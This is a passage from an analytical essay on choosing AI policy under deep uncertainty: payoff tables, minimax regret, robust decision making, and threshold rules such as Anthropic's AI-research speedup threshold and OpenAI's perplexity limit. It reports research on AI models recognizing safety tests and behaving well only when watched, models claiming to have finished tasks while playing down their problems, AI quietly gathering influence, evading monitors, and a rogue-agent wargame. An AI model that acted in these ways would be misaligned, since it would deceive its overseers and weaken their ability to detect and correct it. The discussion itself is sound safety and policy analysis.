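Ten passes would raise confidence to 85 percent if the results were independent. But a system that recognizes one test will probably recognize similar ones, and if the first result determines all the others, ten passes provide no more evidence than one. Making the test harder to recognize would help more. If a misaligned system passed only 20 percent of the time, a single pass would raise confidence to 83 percent.

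Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that alignment is hard chooses Delay in the payoff table. If we treat the chance that this system is misaligned as the chance that alignment is hard, one pass lowers it to 46 percent, and Delay is still better. Three independent passes would lower it to 37.4 percent, just below the switching point.

How often real models recognize tests therefore matters. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, thinks the effect of this recognition on test results is fairly small. In *Alignment is not solved*, he describes audits in which one AI puts a model into tempting situations, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people, and another AI judges what the model does. By this measure, Anthropic's models became much better aligned between May and November 2025.

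While training Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that had made the model much more likely to recognize tests. The final version recognized fewer tests and misbehaved less. If recognition had been hiding a lot of misbehavior, reducing it should have made the test results worse. This is evidence for Leike's view, though weaker than a controlled experiment, because other parts of the training may have improved the model's behavior at the same time.

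By August 2026, Anthropic was more confident. Its *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. Four arguments support this conclusion, including experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones. From each argument alone, Anthropic concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together, the arguments make a strong case if they would fail for different reasons. But the report acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, which could weaken several of the arguments at once.

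### What today's models can't show

Even a perfect test of today's models would not settle the main question, because the matrix is about future systems. Evan Hubinger, another alignment team leader at Anthropic, considers most current models "pretty well aligned". He argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that this is weak evidence about how hard alignment will be, because the difficult problems have not arrived yet. People can still read what a model has done and judge whether it was acceptable, but they will lose this ability when models do things too complex for them to follow.

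In early 2024, Hubinger estimated the probabilities of three ways in which training could produce catastrophic misalignment. He estimated a 5 to 10 percent chance that it would come from the initial training on text, and has since lowered this to 1 to 5 percent because larger models have not shown the problem. He estimated a 10 to 15 percent chance that further training would bring out a catastrophically misaligned character. Developers have seen further training bring out misaligned characters, but so far only in forms that are easy to detect.

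Hubinger gave the highest figure, 20 to 25 percent, to training on long tasks in the real world. For example, an AI trained to run a company profitably for years might learn to gather money and influence for its own purposes and hide this from its developers. When he wrote in November 2025, developers had done little training of this kind. Current models would therefore behave well whether or not the danger is real, so their good behavior is little evidence against it. *How difficult is AI alignment*, a follow-up to the ten-level scale, adds that alignment becomes harder to verify at the higher levels, where evidence matters most.

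Redwood Research studies how to use untrusted AI safely, and its post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* disputes even the claim that current models are well aligned. It reports that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often skipped the harder parts of large tasks, claimed to have finished and played down the problems. Other AIs that reviewed the work sometimes believed these claims. The tasks were unusually long and difficult, so most users would see less of this. The post gives a 70 percent chance that these particular faults will be greatly reduced within a year, but expects similar ones to persist in work that even experts find hard to check.

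Alignment research is partly work of that kind, which matters for Leike's plan. The plan only requires people to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to continue it, rather than align superintelligence directly. One reader objected that human science corrects its errors because different people make different mistakes, whereas thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. Leike thinks people will still be able to understand and check the work of a human-level AI researcher.

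### How far apart researchers are

Some specialists have become much more optimistic. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that AI improves smoothly enough for developers to learn from repeated failures. David Dalrymple, a program director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent.

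If we treat extinction as the outcome of proceeding when alignment is hard, Dalrymple's change of mind reverses the payoff table's recommendation. His old estimate is above the switching point of 37.5 percent, and his new one is far below it. But the table assigns extinction a value of 0, only 100 units worse than the best outcome. For someone who values it at −1,000, the switching point is 2.8 percent, and even his new estimate favors Delay.

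Others remain much more worried. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center, who recently joined OpenAI's board. Christiano puts the risk that AI takes over within the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

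The implications of that last judgment depend on whether the approaches would fail independently or together. Suppose there are three, each with a 40 percent chance of working. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 22 percent, and Proceed is the better choice in the payoff table. If they would fail only together, because of one hidden difficulty, the chance is 60 percent, and Delay is better. Two researchers could therefore agree on each approach's chance of working and still give opposite advice.

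The outcome also depends on effort. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 percent. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science, believes safe AI is possible but that companies will not build it without regulation. Hubinger is confident that developers would succeed if they only had to train away visible misbehavior, but one critic doubts they would succeed even then unless companies and governments take the danger more seriously. If these critics are right, a government could choose the correct strategy for an easy world and still fail because nobody did the work.

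### Rehearsing a crisis

Scenarios can also help people prepare for decisions they may have to make quickly. RAND runs two-hour exercises in which 10 to 16 players, many of them in the role of senior security officials, respond to an AI crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. Girven, who works on the project, reports that it has run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours.

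*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions that began in spring 2025. The scenario begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players do not know who is responsible. A week later in the story, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

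The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation around Taiwan. If terrorists had attacked, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI was acting on its own, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so players in every session wanted the government to get better at tracing AI attacks.

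They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure, isolating data centers that might be compromised and planning how to disable dangerous robots. Unlike the strategy matrix, the exercise provides a list of actions that a government can take without knowing which cell of the matrix it is in.

The findings depend on who took part. By RAND's count, 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND or other research organizations, and only seven were current or former senior officials. RAND designed the exercises to find out what information, tools and plans players would want, not to measure whether rehearsing a crisis improves their decisions. What the players wanted is a reasonable guide to gaps in American preparations, but not evidence about how likely such an attack is.

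### When imagining a future makes it seem likelier

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his studies of expert forecasts, found that imagining scenarios in detail can inflate people's probability estimates until those for mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than one. Each scenario seems plausible on its own, and people forget to lower their estimates for the others.

The effect could easily reverse a recommendation. Suppose an adviser puts the probability of hard alignment at 0.30, which favors Proceed. She then imagines several ways alignment could turn out to be hard, and the probabilities she assigns them add up to 0.45. She has learned no new facts, but the payoff table now favors Delay.

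If she gave the same attention to the ways alignment could turn out to be easy, her estimates for those might add up to 0.85. The total probability would then be 1.30, which is impossible. Scaling both figures down to add up to one puts the probability of hard alignment at about 0.35, which changes the recommendation back to Proceed. Anyone who uses a scenario matrix to estimate probabilities should therefore describe every cell in similar detail and check that the estimates add up to one before acting on them.

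## Choosing policies that hold up across many futures

A government that doesn't know which future is coming could look for one policy that does acceptably in most of them, instead of matching a strategy to each. Around 2000, Robert Lempert and other researchers at RAND developed a method for this called robust decision making. It aims to improve decisions rather than predictions, as Lempert (2025) explains in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

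### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

In robust decision making, analysts start with a proposed plan and look for the futures in which it would fail. More commonly, they agree on a forecast and then work out the best response to it.

The people involved in the decision first list the policies they could adopt, the uncertainties they can't control and the ways they would measure success. Analysts build a computer model that relates these and run each policy through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain parameters. Statistical software then searches the results for the conditions that best separate failures from successes. The planners revise the policy to cope with those conditions, test it again, and compare the remaining candidates. The model only has to predict what would follow from each set of assumptions, not which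 future will occur.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California, used the method to check its 2005 long-range plan. The plan called for 75 percent more groundwater and 600 percent more recycled water, but it did not account for climate change. Lempert and colleagues report that RAND tested the plan in 200 futures and that it failed in 120 of them. A failure meant that the total cost, including the cost of water shortages, was at least 20 percent above the original estimate.

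The model had six uncertain parameters, but the failures came from three conditions occurring together: rainfall dropped by at least 10 percent, the amount of rain soaking into the aquifers dropped by at least 3 percent, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. Otherwise, the plan did reasonably well.

RAND then tested a version that kept the same first steps but had the agency check every five years whether the gap between supply and demand had grown too large, and respond if it had. This alone cut failures from 120 to about 30. The agency chose this version with some extra recycling and more storage for dry years, which left 25 failures, or one future in eight. It decided against a longer list of early investments that would have removed almost all of these failures, because that plan would have been harder to carry out. According to Lempert and colleagues, even customers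 who doubted climate change supported the result.

### A third option in the payoff table

Revising a plan can also produce a compromise that was not among the original options. Suppose the government choosing between Proceed and Delay could also proceed in stages. Developers would make each system slightly more capable than the last and continue only after it had passed a safety check. If alignment is easy, the checks cause a short delay, and the payoff is 90. If it is hard, the checks reveal the problem early enough to stop, and the payoff is 40.

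The table adds each option's regret, the gap between its payoff and that of the best option for the same future.

| | Payoff if easy | Payoff if hard | Regret if easy | Regret if hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Delay | 70 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Stages | 90 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

The maximum regret for Stages is 10, compared with 30 for Delay and 50 for Proceed. A planner who follows the minimax regret rule chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, which here is Stages, even though it is not the best option in either future.

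A planner who looks only at the worst case chooses Delay, because it never yields less than 50. The planner would choose Delay even if Stages yielded 100 in the easy world and 49 in the hard one.

Calculating each policy's expected value requires p, the probability that alignment is hard. The expected value is 90 − 50p for Stages, 100 − 100p for Proceed and 70 − 20p for Delay, so Stages is the best of the three when p is between 0.2 and about 0.67. The two advisers who put p at 0.30 and 0.45 disagreed when they could choose only Proceed or Delay. Both now prefer Stages, which is worth 75 by the first adviser's estimate and 67.5 by the second's, so they can agree on a policy without settling their dispute about p.

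The worst-case rule also doesn't specify which disaster to guard against. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) urges Washington to find practical steps that both reduce risks and "turbocharge U.S. competitiveness". Two people following the rule could arrive at opposite policies if one thinks the worst case is a rival's victory and the other thinks it is losing control of AI.

### If the safety checks don't work

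The payoff of 40 depends on safety checks revealing hard alignment in time. They may fail to do so, since a misaligned system could recognize a test and behave well until it is too capable to stop. Stages would then yield the same as Proceed in the hard world, 0, and less than Proceed in the easy world, making it the worse policy.

Let w be the probability that the checks work if alignment is hard. Stages then has an average payoff of 40w in the hard world and an overall expected value of 90(1 − p) + 40wp. The table shows when Stages is still the best option.

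| Chance that the checks work | Stages is best if p is between |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 and 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.24 and 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.33 and 0.40 |
| Below 42% | never |

If the checks have a 50 percent chance of working, the two advisers disagree again. The first prefers Proceed by 70 to 69, and the second prefers Delay by 61 to 58.5. The compromise settles their dispute about alignment only if they are confident that the checks will work.

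The minimax regret choice depends on how the planner describes the problem. If the planner uses the average payoff of 40w, Stages remains the choice as long as w is above 0.5. But suppose the planner treats "alignment is hard and the checks fail" as a third future, in which Delay yields 50 and the other two options yield nothing. The largest regret of Stages is then 50, so the choice becomes Delay, whose largest regret is 30. This holds even if the chance that the checks fail is one in a million, because minimax regret doesn't weight futures by their probability.

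### How far anyone has applied this to AI

A 2023 series of online essays proposed applying these methods to AI governance. A model would simulate governments, companies and users, each following their own rules, and software would search for policies that do well in tens of thousands of futures. The author sketched one such model for fairness in AI systems and another for existential risk, but ran neither. A 2026 proposal was to offer this kind of modeling to AI policy groups as free software or through a consultancy. Its author knew of nobody already doing this and worried that policy groups might not have time to take part.

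Other work recommends the approach without carrying it out. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance and says it can reveal unintended consequences before a rule takes effect. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues generally for using several models and planning to learn along the way. RAND's list of areas where it uses robust decision making includes water, energy and coastal protection, but not AI.

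*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) uses the ideas behind the method to criticize AI companies' safety policies. These policies specify when a company will hold back a model, but include little about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. Mengesha proposes a public registry with a list of written crisis scenarios. Each organization would file in advance what it would do in each scenario, and the registry would check these plans for gaps and conflicts. The paper describes the registry but does not simulate it.

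Lempert has also worked directly on AI governance, using a different method. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) reports on a one-day workshop in which 12 participants read two descriptions of a flourishing world in 2045 and worked out how society might get there. The exercise can suggest policies worth testing, but the organizers deliberately left out catastrophes, so it can't show whether those policies would hold up in a bad future.

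Two papers did run computer models. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) simulates an organization that decides how much authority to give an AI. It tests the decision rule on unreliable, noisy, improving and reliable AI, and finds that the rule reduces the AI's authority when the AI's behavior gets worse and increases it when the evidence improves. This is a stress test, but it covers only one organization's internal rule in four artificial situations.

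*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to public policy. For political manipulation by AI, it starts with 31 possible measures, such as teaching digital literacy in schools, which can be combined into just over two billion packages. An algorithm repeatedly varies and recombines promising packages, and a language model rewrites short stories about the harm as if each package were in force. A package's score depends on how much less harmful the new stories seem, what experts think the measures would cost, and how much members of the public want them.

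This is almost the reverse of robust decision making, because it searches a huge number of policies but only three stories per harm. The scores also measure how serious a harm appears to readers, not how much a policy would reduce it. The results depend heavily on values. When all three considerations count equally, the algorithm selects only a few cheap and popular measures, but it selects many when reducing harm matters most.

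None of these projects tests a national AI strategy across thousands of possible futures, partly because planners lack a good model. Engineers know roughly how rainfall becomes drinking water, but nobody has an accepted formula for how a year of safety research changes the risk from superintelligence.

### A small trial run

Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence is simple enough to illustrate such a test. The table uses it to compare four policies in nine futures. The calculations apply no discounting and use Bostrom's life expectancies of 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years after a successful launch. Each entry is a policy's regret, which is how many fewer years of life expectancy it gives than the best of the four policies in that future.

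| Starting risk | Yearly reduction in risk | Launch now | Wait 3 years | Wait 5 years | Wait 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 0 | 70 | 115 | 218 |
| 20% | 10% | 0 | 8 | 26 | 97 |
| 20% | 50% | 149 | 0 | 37 | 170 |
| 50% | 1% | 0 | 28 | 47 | 94 |
| 50% | 10% | 209 | 81 | 34 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 521 | 0 | 0 | 122 |
| 80% | 1% | 30 | 17 | 10 | 0 |
| 80% | 10% | 515 | 251 | 138 | 0 |
| 80% | 50% | 929 | 38 | 0 | 111 |

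If a regret of up to 50 years is acceptable, waiting five years is acceptable in seven of the nine futures, waiting three years in six, launching now in four and waiting ten years in three. The five-year wait also has the smallest maximum regret, 138 years. It does badly if the risk is low and barely falling, or if the risk starts at 80 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, because five years is then too short. The next step would be to look for a policy that works in both cases, such as a delay whose length depends on measured progress.

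The result depends on which futures the planner includes. Without the three futures that start at 80 percent, the maximum regret is 81 years for the three-year wait and 115 years for the five-year wait, so minimax regret favors the shorter wait. The result also depends on how the planner measures success. If only humanity's survival mattered, and nothing except AI threatened it, waiting ten years would be best in all nine futures.

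### Whether the method hides probabilities

In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine the principle behind the method, which they call robust satisficing. To satisfice is to settle for an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. The main argument for doing so is that the best policy under one estimate of the probabilities may be disastrous under others that the evidence doesn't rule out. If a planner puts p at 0.15, Proceed is the best option, worth 85 compared with 82.5 for Stages. But if the evidence also allows a p of 0.6, Proceed might be worth only 40 and Stages 60. Choosing Stages gives up 2.5 units on the planner's own estimate to avoid losing 20 if p is 0.6.

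The philosopher John Broome, by contrast, thinks planners facing deep uncertainty should still make their best estimates and maximize expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the method of choosing policies that hold up across many futures is too new to have a track record on long-term decisions, so experience can't yet settle the matter. The revised California water plan failed less often in simulations than the original, but that doesn't show that it worked better in practice.

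Counting futures can amount to assigning them probabilities. If a planner gives equal weight to two futures, "easy" and "hard", p is in effect 0.5 and Stages has the highest average payoff. Suppose the planner instead gives equal weight to each of the ten levels of alignment difficulty. Three levels count as easy, so if the other seven count as hard, p is in effect 0.7 and Delay has the highest average payoff. Dividing up the futures differently has changed the recommendation, even though the planner has learned nothing new about alignment.

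Planners can instead test each policy against many possible values of p. This doesn't obviously avoid the problem, because someone who gives equal weight to every value from 0 to 1 and averages them gets 0.5 again. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible reply: if the evidence is too vague to support any exact value, there is no correct p, and planners who count the values at which a policy does well aren't judging which value is likely to be correct. But they note that advocates of the method often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that a correct value exists. They also think the reply fails when planners count futures rather than values of p, since exactly one of those futures will happen.

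### Best, good enough or least regretted

Planners who test policies against many values of p still have to decide what counts as success. They could count how often each policy is best. In the payoff table, Stages is best for 47 percent of the possible values of p, Delay for 33 percent and Proceed for 20 percent. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this method to an election in which each value of p counts as a vote for the policy that is best at that value, and show that similar policies can split the vote. Suppose officials divide Stages into two versions, one worth 91 if alignment is easy and 39 if it is hard, and the other worth 89 and 41. Delay then wins with 32 percent, while the two versions get 31 and 18 percent, even though staging is as good an idea as before.

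Counting how often a policy is good enough avoids this problem. If an expected value of at least 60 is acceptable, Stages qualifies for 60 percent of the values of p, Delay for 50 percent and Proceed for 40 percent. Each version of Stages would also qualify for about 60 percent. But the result can depend on where the threshold is set. If 50 is enough, Delay qualifies for every value of p and Stages for only 80 percent of them.

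Regret has a similar weakness, because a policy's regret depends on which other policies are on the list. Suppose someone adds a long moratorium worth 10 if alignment is easy and 75 if it is hard. Its maximum regret is 90, so a planner following the minimax rule would reject it. But adding it raises the best possible payoff in the hard world from 50 to 75, which increases the maximum regret of Stages from 10 to 35, while Delay's stays at 30. The planner therefore switches from Stages to Delay.

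Mogensen and Thorstad prefer judging policies by a fixed standard rather than by regret, especially for catastrophes. If alignment were impossible and every option led to extinction, no option would involve any regret, because none would be worse than the others, but the outcome would still be catastrophic. RAND's researchers often use regret because decision-makers want to avoid choices that will look foolish compared with the alternatives. Officials' concern about this is understandable, but it is a poor reason to ignore how bad the outcome is.

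A fixed standard shouldn't be the only test either. If any payoff above 40 were acceptable, a badly run delay worth 65 in one future and 45 in the other would pass, even though the original Delay is better in both. Planners can avoid this by using the standard to narrow the list and then discarding any option that another one beats in every future.

### Policies that might hold up

Even without a good model, planners can ask in which futures a proposed policy would do harm. Kokotajlo, Narayanan and their colleagues jointly recommended disclosure rules and audits, which hold up in the two futures their camps expect but might fail in a third. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) identifies two conditions for benefiting from AI: people must keep meaningful control over their lives, and rival states must remain stable enough to make this possible.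 Planners could use both as measures of success when comparing policies.

**Resilience** includes better defenses for hospitals and power grids, stockpiles of medical supplies, and plans for cooperating in a crisis. In a RAND podcast (2026), Michael Mazarr suggests that the countries best able to handle AI's social shocks may be the ones that thrive. These measures are useful against terrorists, hostile states and accidents, and if AI turns out to be safe, the main loss is their cost. Mengesha expects too little investment in them because a few organizations pay for benefits that are spread across society.

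Resilience could do harm if peace between rival states depends on the threat of sabotage, because better defenses would weaken that threat. It could also do harm if alignment is hard and resilience makes governments feel safe enough to neglect prevention. Mengesha, who wants much more preparation for failure, still thinks prevention matters most for existential risks. Resilience is therefore worth adding to most strategies, but it would be dangerous to rely on it instead of preventing the loss of control of a superintelligence.

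Transparency is valuable whichever forecast is right, because it helps governments find out which one is. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) argues that when experts disagree about a risk, policymakers should look for ways to produce evidence faster. But transparency about capabilities can make a race between hostile rivals more dangerous, as in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Publishing research methods could also help a less careful developer catch up. Companies could avoid much of this harm by publishing their safety practices and test results for released models, and sharing details about unreleased models only with inspectors.

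**Incident reporting** requires companies to tell an authority when an AI system causes harm or nearly does. If AI develops slowly, regulators can learn from each report. If it develops very fast, reports may come too late to help, and having few reports could be falsely reassuring. Reports can also cause harm if they reveal a security flaw before users have installed the fix. Keeping reports confidential at first and publishing them later reduces that danger. Mengesha also warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards.

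**Information security** protects a developer's model weights and research from theft. It keeps dangerous models away from criminals and gives a careful leading developer more time to pause before a rival catches up. If the leader were reckless, the same secrecy would do harm by hiding the project from treaty inspectors and the public. Good security would also protect a few people who meant to use superintelligence to seize power. Information security is therefore safer if outside inspectors have access and employees can report dangers without losing their jobs.

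## Rules that take effect when a measurement crosses a threshold

The California water agency adopted a plan that tied some of its later steps to regular checks of supply and demand. AI developers have begun to write similar rules for themselves. A developer states in advance what it will do if a measured quantity reaches a certain value, and then keeps measuring it.

People who disagree about the future can still agree on a threshold rule. Suppose one adviser sees a 10 percent chance that AI will double the pace of AI research within a year, and another sees an 80 percent chance. If both think a doubling would justify slowing down, both can agree to a rule that requires a slowdown if the doubling happens. They still have to agree on what counts as a doubling and who decides whether it has happened.

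### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes it as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks. One of its thresholds, which the company has redefined several times, concerns AI that speeds up AI research.

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling out that it had was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, and the new threshold was AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

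Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the first. The two readings differ greatly because, on Cotra's simple assumptions about labor and experiments, doubling researchers' productivity makes overall progress only about a quarter faster.

The policy changed again in July. As Cotra summarizes it, Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold. The company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI's own work caused the speedup, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

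According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI of the February rewrite, Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap when the threshold is crossed. The roadmap is a public list of targets for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic may pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but crossing the threshold does not oblige it to slow down.

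### How the argument turned to measurement

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are safe enough, and METR has reviewed several parts of them. In May, METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research. It agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that the report's evidence did not establish this.

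Part of that evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's employees used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that the report left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but it accepted it because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

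The August report, written after the July change, concluded that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. In its November review, METR agreed that the risk was low but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. These judgments are compatible because METR treats the threshold as an early warning, which should come while the risk is still low.

Anthropic and Cotra then gave several answers to the same question within a week. In its prospectus for investors, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 6, Cotra argued from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the next two documents. In the report accompanying Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is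 uncertain". In an amended prospectus on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not by what it had observed from current ones.

Zinner notes that the last two statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But the rule was meant to spare people an argument about the future, and it had led to one about definitions and data. People could dispute which earlier period to compare with, whether to judge one model or the whole company, and how to interpret evidence that outsiders could not see.

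The word "expect" also leaves the original disagreement unresolved. If the threshold required an observed doubling, the two advisers could wait for the data. Since an expected doubling is enough, the adviser who gave it an 80 percent chance can say the company has already met the threshold, and the other can deny it. Anthropic resolved this in favor of caution, but a company that wanted to avoid the consequences could use the same wording to argue it expected no doubling.

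### False alarms and missed alarms

Even with an agreed definition, the measurement may be too imprecise to show which side of the threshold a company is on. METR estimated Anthropic's speedup at 1.9, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the true value could easily be above 2.

To calculate the chance, suppose that the uncertainty above the central estimate has a lognormal shape, which means that the logarithm of the speedup follows the upper half of a bell curve. The top of the interval then lies 1.96 standard deviations above the center, and the threshold lies

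1.96 × ln(2/1.9) / ln(2.8/1.9) = 0.26

standard deviations above it. About 40 percent of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so there is roughly a 40 percent chance that Anthropic's progress had really doubled.

The estimated chance depends on the comparison period. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was 10 percent higher than METR's average, progress would have to be 2.2 times as fast as METR's average to cross the threshold, and the chance falls to 23 percent. If AI was already speeding up research in 2025, the right comparison may be with a slower rate, and the chance could be above 50 percent.

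Suppose that a true doubling of progress is dangerous and anything less is safe. A company can then err by slowing down when progress has not doubled (a false alarm) or by carrying on when it has (a missed alarm). In the payoff table, the loss is 30 units for a false alarm and 50 for a missed alarm. The switching point of 37.5 percent is 30 divided by the sum of the two losses.

At 40 percent, Delay is therefore already the better choice, even though the best estimate is still below 2. The next table shows the estimate at which a company should switch to Delay for other costs, assuming the estimate is always as uncertain as METR's.

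| Cost of a missed alarm relative to a false alarm | Slow down if the chance of danger exceeds | Slow down once the estimate reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 2.00 |
| 1.7 times, as in the payoff table | 37.5% | 1.88 |
| 4 times | 20% | 1.69 |
| 9 times | 10% | 1.55 |

Lowering the threshold reduces missed alarms but increases false ones. Suppose estimates are typically off by about 20 percent. If progress is really 2.5 times as fast as before, a threshold of 1.88 fails to trigger 8 percent of the time, and a threshold of 1.55 fails less than 1 percent of the time. But if progress is really only 1.5 times as fast, the 1.88 threshold gives a false alarm 13 percent of the time, and the 1.55 threshold gives one 43 percent of the time.

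Frequent measurement also makes false alarms more common. If each measurement has a 13 percent chance of a false alarm, four independent measurements a year would give at least one false alarm in 43 percent of years. The company could wait for a second reading to confirm the first, but AI would keep improving in the meantime.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. Anthropic's threshold commits the company to safety goals, most of which would be worth pursuing anyway, so a false alarm would do little harm and the threshold should be low. A rule that halted all training would need a higher one. A company could also use several thresholds, for example by inviting outside inspectors when progress reaches 1.5 times the old pace, moving computing power to safety research at 1.75 times and stopping at 2 times. Several thresholds would also match the danger better, since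 progress at 1.99 times the old pace is hardly safer than progress at 2.01 times.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose industry-wide limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and that a developer must show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

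Altman and Brockman favor perplexity as the measure, following an earlier proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values are better. If a model typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

One advantage of perplexity is that it can keep registering improvement after a model answers every question on a test correctly, because a model can nearly always predict text a little better. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures even though they show competitors where the company stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure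 of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate to be one of several measures.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve in return and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Loss doesn't measure what the model learns in the next stage, reinforcement learning, when developers train it to solve problems and write code.

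oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the reply, gives figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is AECI, the benchmark index that METR used.

| Model | Loss (approximate) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. The index has weaknesses, but they are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

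Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can change its loss figure by adjusting how it trains the model or formats the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, by Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on that text is infinite. The model could be extremely capable and still pass any limit that forbids low perplexity. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but subtler versions might be hard to distinguish from ordinary design choices.

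The third drawback is that a limit on perplexity would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, because they would not be allowed to improve pretraining. Hubinger's highest estimate for catastrophic misalignment was for training on long real-world tasks, which is a form of reinforcement learning. The limit could therefore slow AI development but also make AI more dangerous.

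Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training, so a limit on perplexity would not work for long by itself. They also expect developers to accumulate better algorithms that they are not yet allowed to use, which could cause a sudden jump in capabilities when the limit is relaxed. They think the time gained probably outweighs these drawbacks, and that any common standard would make it easier to add better ones. That seems right if companies treat the limit as a first step, but much less so if governments believe it has dealt with the problem.

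According to oaoage, Kaplan would combine several measures: overall capability, how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two bear more directly than perplexity on whether people could lose control, but they are also harder to measure. A model that is good at evading monitoring, for example, may be able to hide that ability from the test.

### Warning time

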